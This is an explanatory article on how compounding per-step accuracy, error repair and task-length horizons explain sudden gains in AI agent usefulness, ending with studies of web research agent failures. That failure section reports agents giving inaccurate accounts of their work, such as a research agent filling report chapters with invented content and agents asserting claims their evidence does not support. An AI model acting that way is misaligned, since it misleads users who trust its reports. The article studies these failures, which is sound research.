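# How incremental post-training improvements produce sudden jumps in agent usefulness

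## What is a sudden jump in an agent's usefulness?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a web search, reads the result, and repeats this until it stops. Developers have built such agents since 2023, first as experiments and later as products for programming, operating a computer and web research. Users often describe the progress as sudden. An agent that barely worked starts to work within weeks, and the changes in training look too small to explain the improvement.

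In 2025 OpenAI published BrowseComp, a test of hard web-search questions. Most existing systems scored under 10%, while the best reached about 50% using specialised methods and a lot of computing (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, 2025). In early 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI at Tesla, wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2026).

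### One question, followed through the loop

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions for AI assistants. One is how many people the US National Institutes of Health website lists as actually enrolled in a clinical trial on the bacterium H. pylori in acne patients, which ran from January to May 2018. The person who recorded the answer took eight steps and eight minutes to find it. A web research agent has to take much the same steps.

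The agent first decides to look in a register of trials, where the number should be, rather than in a news story or journal article. It searches for "h pylori acne", opens one of the results, reads the page, and notes the enrolment figure. Then it checks that the dates match and that the figure is the actual enrolment, not a planned one. If either check fails, it goes back to the search. Otherwise, it answers "90" and stops. The full record of thoughts, actions and results is the agent's trajectory.

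The model only produces text. Ordinary software, called the scaffold, carries out the searches, passes the results back to the model, keeps the notes and limits the number of steps. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness and defines an agentic language model as the model plus the harness.

The acne question has no hard steps and hardly branches, but many research questions branch more. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a browsing test built on Korean sources, separates "multi-hop" questions, where the agent needs one finding before it can phrase the next search, from "parallel-branching" questions, where several independent conditions together identify the answer. In both, an early mistake can make all the later steps wrong.

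### Why the agents of 2023 failed

The first agents to draw wide attention, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, became popular in April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Both were scaffolds around that model. *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2023) describes BabyAGI as making a task list for a goal, adding tasks based on earlier results, and working through them in order of priority.

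The Understanding AI newsletter article *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) recounts how this went. GPT-4 could usually write a reasonable list of tasks and sometimes completed a few of them. But it would make a small mistake early on, fail to correct it, and get further off track with each step. One early reviewer complained that BabyAGI kept changing the first task instead of moving on to the second. By the end of 2023, most people had given up on both programs.

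Mialon and colleagues measured the failure by sorting their questions into three levels, based loosely on the number of steps required: up to about five, five to ten, and arbitrarily many. AutoGPT with GPT-4 answered 14.4% of the questions at the first level, 0.4% (one of 245) at the second and none at the third, while human annotators scored 94%, 92% and 87%. GPT-4 alone, without tools, did better than AutoGPT at the second level, with 2.6%. This comparison is imperfect, because the researchers suspected that the way AutoGPT called GPT-4 was partly responsible for its poor result. When they chose GPT-4's tools by hand for each question, it scored 30.3% and 9.7% on the first two levels. GPT-4 evidently had more of the separate skills than AutoGPT could combine.

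### How a model becomes an agent

In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of documents. All later training is post-training, and two kinds matter most for agents. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate examples of good behaviour, such as trajectories of successful searches. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that earned a reward, such as those that ended in the right answer. This only works if the model succeeds some of the time, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Developers can also rewrite the scaffold, which may change the results considerably without changing the model.

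A model trained by imitation can fail when its own mistakes put it in situations its examples rarely cover, a weakness researchers knew about well before language models. Around 2009 Stephane Ross, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a neural network to copy his driving in a racing game. Ross drove well, so his recordings mostly showed the middle of the road. Once the network drifted towards the edge, it had few examples to go by, made another mistake, and drove off the track. Understanding AI suggests that AutoGPT and BabyAGI may have failed for a similar reason. That is a guess, but it fits the behaviour users saw, and it gives a reason to expect more from trial and error, where the model encounters the situations its own mistakes create. AI companies moved a growing share of their training budgets to post-training during 2024, and systems that could consistently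 finish multi-step assignments appeared in the second half of that year. This timing fits the explanation but is weak evidence by itself, because other things changed in those months too.

### Step accuracy, task success and usefulness

When people say that an agent "works", they may mean any of three things. Step accuracy is the probability that the agent carries out a single step correctly. Task success is the probability that the whole task ends correctly. Usefulness is whether a person gains by handing the task over, after counting the time spent explaining it, waiting, checking answers and repairing the damage from wrong ones.

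The first two can differ greatly. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs 830 of the BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, to control what an agent can find. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 93.49% of the questions when it was given the relevant documents, but only 14.58% when it had to find them with a keyword search and 35.42% with a better search tool. The open model Qwen3-32B answered 83.25% when given the documents, only ten points below GPT-4.1, but 10.36% with the better search tool. These results show that a model can be good at reading evidence and still fail most tasks that require finding it. They aren't a strict measure of step accuracy, because giving a model the documents removes many steps at once.

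Agents with similar task success rates can also differ in usefulness. In the same experiment, with the better search tool, GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Opus 4 had nearly equal accuracy, at 35.42% and 36.14%. Chen and colleagues also asked each model to state how confident it was and compared that with how often it was right. The mismatch was 54.67% for GPT-4.1 and 12.79% for Opus 4, so a person reading Opus 4's answers had a much better idea of how far to trust them.

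Small differences in task success can matter a great deal when an agent already rarely fails. Mialon and colleagues point out that a system with a 1% error rate and one with no errors get almost the same test score, but only the first needs a human in the loop.

### A jump and a felt jump

A jump is a change clearly larger than the earlier trend predicts. To claim one, a person needs several earlier measurements on the same test, a projection from them, and some idea of how much the results normally vary. Suppose successive versions of an agent score 20%, 24%, 29% and 33%. The trend predicts a next score of about 38%, so a score of 55% would very likely be a jump.

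Whether a score counts as a sudden jump also depends on the form of the trend. After scores of 2%, 4% and 8%, a score of 16% is above the 12% predicted by a straight line through the last two points, but it matches steady doubling.

A felt jump is a change that users experience as sudden, whether or not any trend broke. In early 2024, for example, the software company StackBlitz tried to build a product that writes whole apps from a prompt, but found that the models' code wasn't accurate enough. After a new generation of models arrived in the middle of the year, StackBlitz's developers concluded that they could now build the product, which became Bolt.new. The anecdote doesn't show whether the models' accuracy had departed from its earlier trend.

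Karpathy's remark is evidence that he felt a jump. He attached "a number of asterisks" to it, and The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* quotes him on "some kind of threshold of coherence", which describes an experience without measuring it. The BrowseComp gap of 2025 is a measurement, but it compares different systems on one test at its launch. Without earlier scores, it shows that some systems were far better than others, but not how fast any of them had improved.

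### What BrowseComp measures

BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions from OpenAI, has become a standard benchmark for web research agents. Its question writers started from a known answer, such as a person, a place or a thing, and added properties until only that answer fitted. One question asks for a short-lived television series of the 1990s whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, another who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and a third whose father had spent more than three decades in law enforcement. Anyone who has the title can check the cast, but finding the title could mean searching through every series of the decade.

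The writers then had to show that each question was hard. According to *LakeQA* (2026), which reviews earlier tests, they tried up to five simple searches to check that none revealed the answer, and revised the question if another person could solve it within ten minutes. According to Allabadi and colleagues, the writers also confirmed that existing models failed, including ChatGPT with browsing and an early version of Deep Research, OpenAI's web research agent. Any model used to filter the questions this way will start near zero on the finished test, so part of the gap between its score and a later system's comes from how the questions were selected.

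A second language model grades only the agent's short final answer, comparing it with a reference answer. An agent that satisfies all but one of the conditions and names the wrong series gets no credit, while a lucky guess gets full credit. Most of the reference answers are probably correct, but outsiders can't easily confirm all of them. When Chen and colleagues had people verify the evidence for 1,005 of the questions, 830 passed. Most of the others failed because the annotators couldn't collect enough evidence with reasonable effort, which doesn't make the answers wrong. The questions that passed needed about six documents each.

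The format also leaves out much of what people want from a research agent, because long reports and ambiguous questions have no single reference answer. Mialon and colleagues note that real users ask under-specified questions, and that a useful assistant would respond by citing its sources or keeping the most trustworthy one. They excluded such questions from GAIA because answers to them are difficult to grade, and BrowseComp's short, fixed answers also rule them out. An agent could get much better at writing a market overview without improving its BrowseComp score.

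Models can also answer some BrowseComp questions from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested recent models without search tools, giving them four tries at each BrowseComp question, and the best, MiniMax M2.5, got 44.5% right at least once. The paper also introduced 335 new questions that depend on facts from the preceding 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2% on these. With search, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although human searchers needed comparable effort on both. A higher BrowseComp score can therefore come from better recall as well as better search. The 91.5% that OpenAI reports for its newest model in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 launch announcement, may partly reflect such recall.

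### Four possible sources of a jump

A modest change in training could produce a jump, measured or felt, in at least four ways.

The first possible explanation is that small gains compound. One uncorrected mistake can ruin a long task, so a small gain in accuracy at each step may produce a large gain in task success over dozens of steps. If this is right, accuracy on single steps should improve smoothly while the share of finished tasks climbs steeply.

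Learning itself may also be abrupt. A model might improve little over a long stretch of training and then quickly pick up a skill, such as backtracking from a dead end. In that case, its accuracy on individual steps would jump too, so steady improvement in that accuracy would be evidence against this explanation.

All-or-nothing grading could make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. If a task has five conditions, an agent that improves from satisfying two to satisfying four still gets no credit. When it satisfies the fifth, it gets full credit. A score that gave partial credit would have shown the gradual improvement.

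The last candidate is a jump in how much people use the agent. People check all of its work, or decide the agent isn't worth the trouble, until it becomes good enough that delegating is worthwhile. Then their habits change quickly, even if the agent has improved at a constant rate. This can happen on top of any of the others. For example, a small gain per step may raise task success just enough that a user stops redoing the work by hand.

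## How can a small gain per step finish many more tasks?

Suppose an agent must carry out several steps in a row, has the same probability of getting each one right, and can't repair a mistake. It completes the task only if it gets every step right. At 95% accuracy per step, the probability of completing a two-step task is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and for a three-step task it is about 86%. For n steps at step accuracy p, the probability is p^n.

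*When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) calculates this for a 20-step customer-service task. A model with 95% accuracy per step completes the task 36% of the time, and one with 99% accuracy completes it 82% of the time. Retrying until the task succeeds takes an average of 2.8 attempts with the first model and 1.2 with the second.

The formula can also be solved for the number of steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task can become before task success drops to a chosen rate s, and calls this length the horizon length. Setting p^n equal to s and taking logarithms gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so the horizon length is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. The table below gives it for a success rate of 50%, along with the chance of finishing tasks of three lengths. A person needed eight steps for the question about the acne trial.

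| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% task success | Success over 8 steps | Success over 50 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 66% | 8% | 1% |
| 98% | 34 | 85% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 69 | 92% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 96% | 78% | 61% |

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 98% to 99% adds one point on a test of single steps, but it adds seven points to the success rate over eight steps and 24 points over fifty.

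When step accuracy is already high, the 50% horizon is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so the proportion by which errors fall matters more than the number of points gained. Going from 95% to 96% removes a fifth of the errors and adds three or four steps to the horizon, while going from 99% to 99.5% removes half of them and adds 69 steps. Progress can therefore seem to slow on single-step tests. Doubling the horizon from 32 to 64 steps requires raising step accuracy from 97.9% to 98.9%, and doubling it again to 128 steps takes only about another half a point.

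A stricter success requirement shortens the horizon a lot. Siraj and Barbati consider irreversible actions, such as payments, where the agent gets one attempt and must succeed 90% of the time. A model with 95% accuracy per step meets that requirement on tasks of up to two steps, and a model with 99% accuracy meets it on tasks of up to ten.

### Steep, but without a break

If five versions of an agent have error rates of 8%, 4%, 2%, 1% and 0.5% per step, they succeed on a 50-step task about 2%, 13%, 36%, 61% and 78% of the time. Each new version halves the error rate and doubles the length of task the agent can complete at a given success rate. The third version's 36% still looks like a jump, because a straight line through the first two scores would put it at about 24%.

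Task success, p^n, rises smoothly with step accuracy p. For a 50-step task at 98% step accuracy, each additional tenth of a point in step accuracy adds about two points to task success. A developer who tested the agent after every such gain would see success climb quickly but steadily. Users who only get the releases with 98% and 99% step accuracy would see it go from 36% to 61% in one update.

Compounding can thus explain why task success rises quickly and why the rise can feel like a jump. It can't by itself produce a true break in task success, which would require a jump in step accuracy or a change in something the formula leaves out.

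### What repairing errors changes

Agents recover from some errors, for instance by going back to the search after opening the wrong trial record. The formula doesn't account for this, because it counts any error as a failed task. Let r be the share of errors that the agent notices and repairs before they do harm. A step then ruins the task only if the agent makes an error, with probability 1 − p, and fails to repair it, with probability 1 − r, so the failure rate per step is (1 − p)(1 − r).

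An agent with 95% step accuracy that repairs 60% of its errors has a failure rate of 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 per step, the same as an agent with 98% step accuracy that never repairs anything. Repairing those errors raises its 50% horizon from 14 steps to 34, although it makes as many mistakes as before. If it repairs 80% of its errors, it matches an agent with 99% accuracy, and at 90% it matches one with 99.5%.

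Increasing the repair rate r also helps more when r is already high. Raising it from zero to 10% lengthens the horizon by about a tenth, while raising it from 80% to 90% doubles the horizon. Training an agent to check its work and backtrack could therefore help it finish considerably more tasks, even if it gets no better at a single search.

Repairs add steps, which can also fail. In a task of 34 steps, an agent with 95% step accuracy makes 1.7 errors on average and, at a repair rate of 60%, fixes about one of them. If each repair takes three extra steps, the task grows to 37 steps and success drops from 50% to about 47%. Checking can also introduce new errors. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their earlier answers at every turn, some models made arithmetic mistakes while doing so. Others benefited at first but filled their context windows sooner because the checks were long.

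Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. We can't calculate r from these figures because the sample excludes runs that a repair saved. The researchers also used a language model to annotate the runs. Still, the agents in most of these runs had the information they needed to catch the mistake, so r could have been higher without better search.

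### Does step accuracy stay constant?

The formula assumes that the tenth step is as easy to get right as the first. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave the model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. Models made almost no mistakes when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers.

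Seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families were tested on this task and told to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of a run without mistakes. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would take 69 turns to fall below 50%.

Accuracy fell as the runs went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so old mistakes carrying forward could not alone explain the drop. They considered two possible causes, the growing length of the conversation and the presence of the model's own mistakes in it.

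To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a set in which a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone does some harm. Models with more than 200 billion parameters had almost no such loss. But the more errors the researchers put into the history, the more errors the models made next, including the largest ones.

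Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because pre-training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of a text full of errors is another error. In a model with this weakness, preventing an early mistake also makes later steps more accurate, so a small improvement could raise task success by more than p^n predicts.

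The effect was absent in the Qwen3 models when they ran in thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Two things could explain this, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Alibaba, the developer of Qwen3, had trained the models to think with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting the task right and not for continuing the text plausibly. The software also deleted the models' earlier reasoning from the history, so they approached each turn more or less afresh. Deleting older turns also helped models that weren't using thinking mode, which suggests that deleting the reasoning accounts for at least part of the result. Merely asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect.

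### What the step counts mean

The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single reply. They named many words at once and found the largest number of words for which the model still gave the correct sum at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models they tested failed beyond about six words. Among the thinking models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

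These results illustrate how small gains compound when accuracy is already very high. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, an 80% chance of completing 432 steps without error would require a step accuracy of about 99.95%, and the same chance of completing 2,176 steps would require about 99.99%. A gain of about 0.04 percentage points per step would therefore account for a fivefold increase in task length.

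The counts don't mean that GPT-5 could take 2,176 actions in a row as an agent, because it received all the words in one message and no website returned anything unexpected halfway through. Sinha and colleagues describe improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. A real agent chooses among many possible actions, several plans may be correct, and the difficulty of each step depends on the plan. Their measure of task success also gives no credit for correcting a mistake. They also note that a model could in theory learn to add a list of numbers in parallel instead of step by step, so they repeated the single-reply test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel, and got similar results.

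They also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from more realistic tests. About 20% of the failures on GAIA resembled it, compared with 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. The researchers judged these cases by hand and acknowledge that deciding whether a step in such a task was correct is subjective. If the estimate for GAIA is roughly right, most failures on research-like questions have other causes.

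Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found a similar decline with different tasks and nine models. Of three simple curve shapes, the one based on p^n fitted best in 28 of 36 model-task combinations. But within long runs, average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

In one of Mittal's tasks, an agent had to follow a hidden chain, using a tool at each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight links. If its accuracy per step had stayed constant, doubling the chain to sixteen links would have squared the success rate, giving 76%, but the model succeeded only 13% of the time. Mittal's tasks are synthetic and the models were old by 2026, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents.

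Mittal and Sinha's team disagree about whether shortening the history a model sees helps it on long tasks. In the Sinha team's running-sum task, models lasted longer when they saw only the most recent turns. In Mittal's experiments, shortening the history made success fall faster as tasks grew longer. The tasks themselves probably explain the difference. To continue a running sum, a model needs only the latest total, and anything older can only mislead it. Mittal suggests that models on the other tasks lost earlier reasoning they still needed. A web research agent would have the same problem if it forgot which sources it had already ruled out.

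Step accuracy also depends heavily on the kind of step. Siraj and Barbati tested 15 open models on two synthetic tasks. In one, the models had to track the total of a customer's order, and the most reliable model made about one error in 2,000 steps. In the other, they had to choose the right tool call to change a customer's orders, and the best rate was about one error in 80 steps. By the formula, these error rates give 50% horizons of almost 1,400 steps and 55 steps.

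The simple formula still predicted fairly well how models compare. Siraj and Barbati used it to estimate the task length beyond which the more reliable of two models uses less energy or time per completed task. The estimate fell within the observed range in 72 of 88 cases. But they counted a run as successful only while every step was correct, so they couldn't test whether the prediction would hold when models recover from mistakes.

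### Measuring length in human time

Outside such experiments, it is often unclear what should count as a step or how many steps a task has. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

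To measure an agent's 50% horizon, METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the agent's success rate against task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The horizon also covers only some kinds of work, since METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people timed on these tasks start without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours for a new hire than for someone who knows the project.

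### Ord's half-life

METR's data left it unclear why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't do a sixteen-hour one, which might just be two eight-hour tasks in a row. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed an explanation that applies the p^n formula to minutes of human working time.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, borrowed the idea of a hazard rate from the study of survival times. An agent's hazard rate is its chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given that it hasn't failed so far. Ord assumed this chance is the same for each minute of a task, measured by how long a person would take. The agent's success rate then falls exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

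The assumption makes it possible to calculate the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The second is about a quarter of the first, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted third given the noise in the data.

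Ord presented constant hazard as a simple starting point that later evidence might overturn, and he noted that human results didn't fit it. Human success on METR's tasks was about 50% at an hour and a half. Under constant hazard, that rate would fall to about 6% at twelve hours, but it stayed above 20%. One possible reason is that people are better than AI agents at correcting earlier mistakes. Another is that the human data combine people of different ability, and success on long tasks mostly reflects what the most capable people can do.

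### Hamilton's reanalysis and Ord's concession

In early 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data using the Weibull distribution, which allows the hazard rate to change. The success rate on a task of length t is 0.5^((t/T)^k), where T is the 50% horizon and k is the shape parameter. The hazard is constant when k = 1, as in Ord's version. It falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1.

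On 4 February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong because Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, by a statistically significant margin. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He gives typical values of k as about 0.6 for models and 0.37 for people.

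The table shows how much these values matter for agents, or people, with the same 50% horizon.

| Assumption | A quarter of the horizon | At the horizon | Twice the horizon | Ten times the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 84% | 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| Typical model (k = 0.6) | 74% | 50% | 35% | 6% |
| People (k = 0.37) | 66% | 50% | 41% | 20% |

Under Hamilton's curve, agents do worse on short tasks than constant hazard predicts and better on long ones, and their success rate rises less steeply as they improve. If an agent's horizon grows from two hours to sixteen, its success rate on a four-hour task rises from 25% to 84% under constant hazard, but from 35% to 74% under Hamilton's curve with k = 0.6. Compounding still turns a gain per step into many more finished tasks, but the constant-hazard formula makes the rise look steeper than METR's data suggest.

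Ord found it striking that k had hardly changed as models improved. The improvement came from a change in the distribution's other parameter, which lowers the hazard by the same factor at every point. In the web version of his 2025 essay, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, he had explained that halving the hazard at every point doubles the horizon at every success rate. By this measure, models have become less likely to fail at any point, but their success rate still falls more steeply with task length than people's does.

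A falling hazard rate can be consistent with the experiments in which models made more mistakes as they went on. Sinha and colleagues measured accuracy over all runs, including those already full of errors, whereas the hazard rate covers only runs that haven't yet failed. METR's horizon data record whether an agent finished tasks of various lengths, not when it went wrong. Hamilton's curve therefore describes how success differs between short and long tasks, and the idea that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through one task is an interpretation.

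Another interpretation, which Ord had raised in a footnote in 2025, is that some tasks may be easier per minute than others. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time on half of all tasks and 91% of the time on the other half. If every task instead had the average step accuracy of 95%, the agent would complete 36% of 20-step tasks and under 1% of 100-step tasks. With the mixture, it completes 48% and 18%. Almost all of the successes over 100 steps come from the easier tasks, so the hazard appears to fall even though it is constant within every task.

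METR's figures suggest that tasks do differ this much. An agent based on GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, made six attempts at each of a set of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an independent 50% chance on each attempt, it would succeed all six times on fewer than 2% of the tasks. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, also found differences between kinds of work. They tested ten open models on tasks that take people from under five minutes to over two hours, and gave partial credit. On the longer tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. They note that the time a person needs can be a poor guide to the number of steps an agent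 needs.

### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

For many jobs a 50% success rate is useless, and the task length that matters is the one at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time. METR doesn't report that figure. Measuring it would require very short tasks, which are hard to design and hard to time reliably with people. It would also require many more tasks, because an agent that succeeds 99% of the time fails only about once in a hundred attempts. A few faulty tasks could distort the result. If one task in a hundred is impossible, even a perfect agent scores only 99%.

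Extending a fitted curve doesn't solve the problem, because curves that are similar around the 50% horizon can diverge for very short tasks. METR's logistic curve fits the existing data slightly better than Hamilton's Weibull curve, but Ord reports that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length that METR's curve gives. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible on general grounds, but he concedes that the data are inconclusive. For an agent with a two-hour horizon at 50%, the 99% horizon would be a little under two minutes with constant hazard, about six seconds with a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, and, by Ord's ratio, about two minutes with METR's curve.

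## Where do web research agents go wrong?

The formulas for compounding errors treat all mistakes alike. In real research runs, some mistakes happen constantly and do little harm, while others are rare and usually spoil the answer. So how much a fix improves an agent depends on which mistakes it removes as well as how many.

### From the first query to the final answer

An agent looking for the acne trial could go wrong with its first query. If it searched for "acne treatment" instead of "h pylori acne", it would get pages of general skincare advice. With a better query it might still pick the wrong source, such as a news story that gives only the planned enrolment. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (Wan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake, in which an agent looking for a researcher's earliest publication relies on an incomplete secondary source and gets the answer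 wrong.

Agents also ignore some of the conditions users set. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that searches for jobs but ignores the user's requirement that the job be full-time. The search still returns jobs, so nothing alerts the agent to the omission.

An agent can also misread a useful page. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent was asked which fruits in a 2008 painting by Janet Fish also appeared on an ocean liner's breakfast menu. The agent found a partial description mentioning watermelon, pears and lemons, and took it for a complete list. Later searches pointed to bananas, but the agent declared that the painting contained none and that the question must be mistaken. The correct answer was pears and bananas.

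In another run, the agent settled on an answer too early. The question described a snooker match by the players' scoring breaks, the years in which the loser could have turned professional, and the month in which the referee gained international status. The agent chose the 2021 UK Championship final, in which Zhao Xintong beat Luca Brecel, before it had checked most of these conditions. It then noted that Zhao had turned professional in 2016, within the required years, although the condition applied to the loser. It searched several more sources for the referee's date, didn't find it, and kept the match anyway.

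Searches like these can go on until the scaffold's step limit ends the run. Long runs also fill up the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The runs that Wan and colleagues collected averaged 33 steps and 8.2 million tokens (short pieces of text), far more than the model's context window could hold. According to *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), an overloaded context is the main problem for agents that write long reports.

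Finally, the answer may contain claims that nothing in the search supports. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which Perplexity's research agent was asked to review twenty years of work on corrosion inhibitors using bibliographic databases. The agent couldn't access the databases, but it kept to its plan of 11 chapters and filled them with text generated without the data.

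### How four studies counted the errors

Four of these studies sort the failures from many runs into types. They differ in what they examined and in who did the labelling.

| Study | What it examined | Who labelled the errors | Main counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 2,790 runs on 465 questions | AI models proposed errors, experts decided | 67.7% of runs contained an error; evidence gaps were the most common type |
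| Wan and colleagues | Failed runs among 90 tasks | Two people | 555 errors; finding sources was the largest class, then reasoning |
| Zhan and colleagues | Six agents on 100 difficult queries | AI models, with a human audit | 10–15% of claims had no support in the evidence |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 1,000 long reports | AI models, with experts checking samples | Invented content made up 19% of failures |

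Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two scaffolds, MiroFlow and OAgent. The questions came from GAIA, BrowseComp and XBench, a Chinese test of search and tool use. The researchers divided each trajectory into spans, which are stretches of work with one local aim, such as checking a date. A span counted as an error if the agent made or relied on a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affected its path to the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes the agent corrected didn't count.

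Two AI models proposed which parts of each run contained errors, and two experts from a team of seven checked these proposals against the full record. The researchers then sorted the errors into 18 types in six families: misusing the question's conditions, searching badly, lacking evidence, confusing one person or thing with another, processing information incorrectly, and losing control of the process.

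Wan and colleagues studied a single agent, Cognitive Kernel-Pro with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which got about half of the 90 tasks wrong. For each failure, two annotators compared the run with a person's solution and listed the agent's errors, about a dozen per failed run. They classified these as problems with finding sources, reasoning, understanding the problem, carrying out actions, or reaching the step limit.

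To measure hallucination, Zhan and colleagues broke each trajectory into single claims and actions and had AI models check them. Two other agents had hallucinated heavily on most of the queries, and 25 queries had no valid answer, so the error rates are higher than ordinary users should expect. Besides making unsupported claims, the agents attributed 7% to 21% of claims to the wrong source. They also failed to act on some of the conditions in the queries, from 4% for OpenAI's agent to 28% for Salesforce's.

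Zhang and colleagues asked agents for long reports instead of short answers. Five AI models described the failures in their own words, and the researchers, with help from human experts, merged the descriptions into a taxonomy of 14 failure modes called DEFT. Problems with reasoning made up 28.14% of the failures, retrieval 33.10%, and writing the report 38.76%. The two most common modes were invented content, at 18.95%, and collecting too little outside information, at 16.30%. These are shares of all failures, so they don't show how many reports contained invented content.

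### Bad searches or bad decisions?

Two of the studies seem to disagree about searching. Wan and colleagues found that most failures began when agents looked for sources, especially when they used the wrong evidence or relied on generic searches. Wang and colleagues found errors in only 2.9% of the spans where agents searched, but in 60.5% of those where agents chose between candidates or committed to an answer, and in 51.8% of those where they wrote the final answer.

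Most of this disagreement probably comes from how the two studies define errors. Suppose an agent never finds the register of trials and takes the enrolment figure from a news story. In one study, annotators comparing the run with a person's solution would record a missing source, which is a search error. Under the other study's span definition, the failed search is harmless, and the agent makes a decision error when it accepts the news story's figure.

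The instructions may also have affected how annotators classified errors. Wan and colleagues told their annotators to compare how the agent and the person worked, and listed "finding sources" first among the things to look for. It turned out to be the largest class. The result could still be right, but annotators with a different list might have divided the same errors differently.

The four studies' findings are more consistent about what went wrong than about when. In all four, agents often claimed more than their evidence supported. Evidence gaps were the most common fault in the span study, and the other three also report overconfident or invented claims. In DEFT, invented content and insufficient outside information tended to occur together. Plausibly, the agent fails to find the information it needs and invents content to replace it, although a correlation doesn't establish the order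 of events.

Agents also repeatedly drop or misread conditions. These mistakes and evidence errors were the most common first errors in the span study, and failure to understand the user's requirements made up 10.55% of the failures in long reports. Improving search results alone would leave many of these errors in place.

### How much depends on the judge and the agents

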